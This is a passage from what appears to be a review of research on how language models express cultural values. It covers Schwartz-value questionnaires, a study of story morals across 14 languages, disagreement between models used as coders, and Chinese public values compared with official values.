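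DeepSeek's written reasons suggest more simply that the models may differ in how they play the role of a respondent rather than in their values. DeepSeek often declined to describe itself as having ambitions, on the grounds that it is an AI. Gemini also denied wanting to impress anyone, but then looked for a sense in which the item applied to it. The study also covers only the order of priorities and has no human sample. Power ranks last in most countries, so a low rating for it is weak evidence of specifically Chinese values.

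### Lessons people and models draw from stories

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* raises a further objection to questionnaires. Their purpose is so obvious that a model can give culturally fitting answers without acting on them when it advises someone. The purpose of a free-writing task is less obvious, and the writing can also reveal values that no questionnaire includes.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and models for the morals of stories. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different languages, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote the moral in a sentence, producing 588 morals. Seven models did the same task in the role of a native speaker who had grown up in the country.

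The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals that people wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of about .42, compared with .57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and .68 for GPT-4o. For a Dutch detective novel, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice. People wrote that even experienced detectives make mistakes, or that it is sometimes better not to know.

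This shows that the models vary too little across languages, but not that they impose an English reading. Two people writing in the same language were only about .01 more similar than two people writing in different languages. Most of the human variation is therefore between individuals, and a model that loses it will also look uniform across languages. Wu and Piper also removed about 12% of the human morals because those morals resembled AI output. This exaggerates the contrast between humans and models, although the main results held when they put the morals back.

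In a second survey, people chose GPT-4o's morals over human-written ones more often than not, even when the human author shared their language and country. When both morals were written by humans, they slightly preferred the one from their own culture. Readers can therefore prefer a polished moral with broad appeal even if it isn't typical of any culture, so preference is a poor test of how well a moral reflects local values.

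### Models as coders

Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini mark which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expresses. The table covers five of these values and shows how often each coder found them.

| Value | People's morals, coded by GPT-4o | People's morals, coded by Gemini | GPT-4o's morals, coded by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's morals, coded by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17% | 65% | 45% | 73% |
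| Self-direction | 16% | 42% | 43% | 65% |
| Benevolence | 13% | 29% | 33% | 41% |
| Hedonism | 3% | 9% | 1% | 7% |
| Power | 3% | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Both coders found common values such as security more often in GPT-4o's morals than in people's, and found power and hedonism less often. Wu and Piper conclude that models concentrate on widely shared values. They also say that models neglect achievement, but the figures don't consistently support this.

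The prompts may explain part of the result. The models had to give a moral that reflected values "important and widely accepted in your culture", while people only had to give the story's central lesson. A model that followed its instructions would favour common values regardless of what it had learned about the country.

The coding is the weaker part of the study. The two coders agreed on 85% of decisions, but most of those decisions were to mark a rare value as absent. One coder found security in 17% of the human morals and the other in 65%, so they agreed about security on at most 52% of them. The share of human morals that fit none of the ten values was 36% according to GPT-4o and 5% according to Gemini. This share matters most here because it indicates how much of what people write falls outside Schwartz's theory. The moral "Fate always finds you", for example, is hard to place anywhere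 on the circle.

Other models' ratings conflict in the same way. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed each Schwartz value. For 48% of the texts, at least one model's rating was positive and another's negative. When the models ranked texts against each other instead, the share with conflicting results fell to 29%, and the results agreed better with human labels. Ranking would help with story morals too, but it would still sort them into Schwartz's categories. To find local values, researchers have to group the morals by meaning first and name the groups afterwards, ideally with readers from each country.

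### Who defines a country's values

A local list of values doesn't necessarily describe local people, because governments and scholars draw up such lists for many purposes, including to change what people value. *The development of a glossary of contemporary Chinese values* (Pan and Huang, 2023) provides data for checking this in China. In 2021, Pan and Huang asked 952 people what was most important to them personally and counted the words in their answers. They also counted the values in four volumes of Xi Jinping's *The Governance of China*, recording repeated statements only once.

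| Value | Mentions by the public (of 1,603) | Mentions in the books (of 417) |
|---|---|---|
| Family affection | 332 | 7 |
| Health | 268 | 3 |
| Money | 99 | None listed |
| Freedom | 70 | 2 |
| Honesty (integrity) | 41 | 19 |
| Patriotism | 38 | 11 |
| Harmony | 7 | 22 |
| Rule of law | 5 | 6 |
| Democracy | None listed | 3 |

The 12 official values account for about 12% of the public's mentions, and more than a third of those are of freedom. Family affection and health account for 37% of all mentions. A model that ranked harmony and rule of law first when answering as a Chinese person would be closer to the books than to the public.

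The wording of the question probably widened the difference. People asked what matters to them personally will think of their family before the legal system, even if they care about both. Health was also on people's minds during the pandemic, and the average respondent was 22. The survey therefore shows which values come to mind first, not that Chinese people reject the official ones.

It also concerns priorities, whereas the three levels are a claim about grouping. Pan and Huang tested grouping separately by asking 1,814 people to choose the five values they held most important from a list of 76, drawn from the public, the books and earlier research. They treated values as close if the same people often chose them. This produced four groups: self-fulfilment, self-cultivation, social development and interpersonal ethics. These don't match the three levels of nation, society and individual.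 The five-value limit affects the result, because choosing one value leaves less room for the others, but this is still better evidence about structure than the official list.

Chinese respondents' answers support the imported theory more than they support the official levels. Wang and colleagues collected PVQ-RR answers from 9,590 people, more than half of them under 18. The values formed roughly the expected circle, with some in unusual positions. Societal security ranked first, whereas benevolence leads in most countries, and the two kinds of power ranked last. In an earlier Chinese study of 2,569 people, obeying rules ranked first, so even the top of the order depends on the sample.

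The evidence behind the Chinese benchmarks is weaker. Students checked whether Xu and colleagues' dilemmas suited Chinese norms, but they started from the official definitions. About 27% of Wu and colleagues' initial rules came from two English-language collections that a model had filtered. Reviewers rewrote rules that conflicted with the official framework, so the final set of rules could not have contradicted it. Five Chinese people who had not worked on the benchmark chose its preferred options 88–98% of the time. This shows that they accept the rules, but not that they organize their values in the same way. Wu and colleagues say that the framework doesn't represent all the values in Chinese society.

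### The human data a local test needs

A fair test would begin by asking a broad sample of Chinese adults what matters to them, both in their own lives and for their country. Another sample would then rate every common answer, along with the 12 official values and Schwartz's values. If the three levels describe how people organize the official values, ratings of two values on the same level should correlate more strongly across people than ratings of two values on different levels. For example, average correlations of .35 within levels and .15 between them would support the official grouping, while .25 for both would not.

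The same people should also answer the dilemmas, choosing between the same two options as the models. Xu and colleagues could then check whether a model's choices are closer to Chinese people's when it answers in Chinese than when it answers in English. As in the other tests of local structure, they would also need an American sample and a second Chinese sample for comparison.

Freedom and rule of law would be a good first pair to test. If Chinese people who choose freedom in one dilemma also tend to choose rule of law in another, the official grouping fits them better on this point than Schwartz's circle does. If Americans showed the opposite pattern, researchers could see whether a model's answers in Chinese follow the Chinese pattern or the American one.
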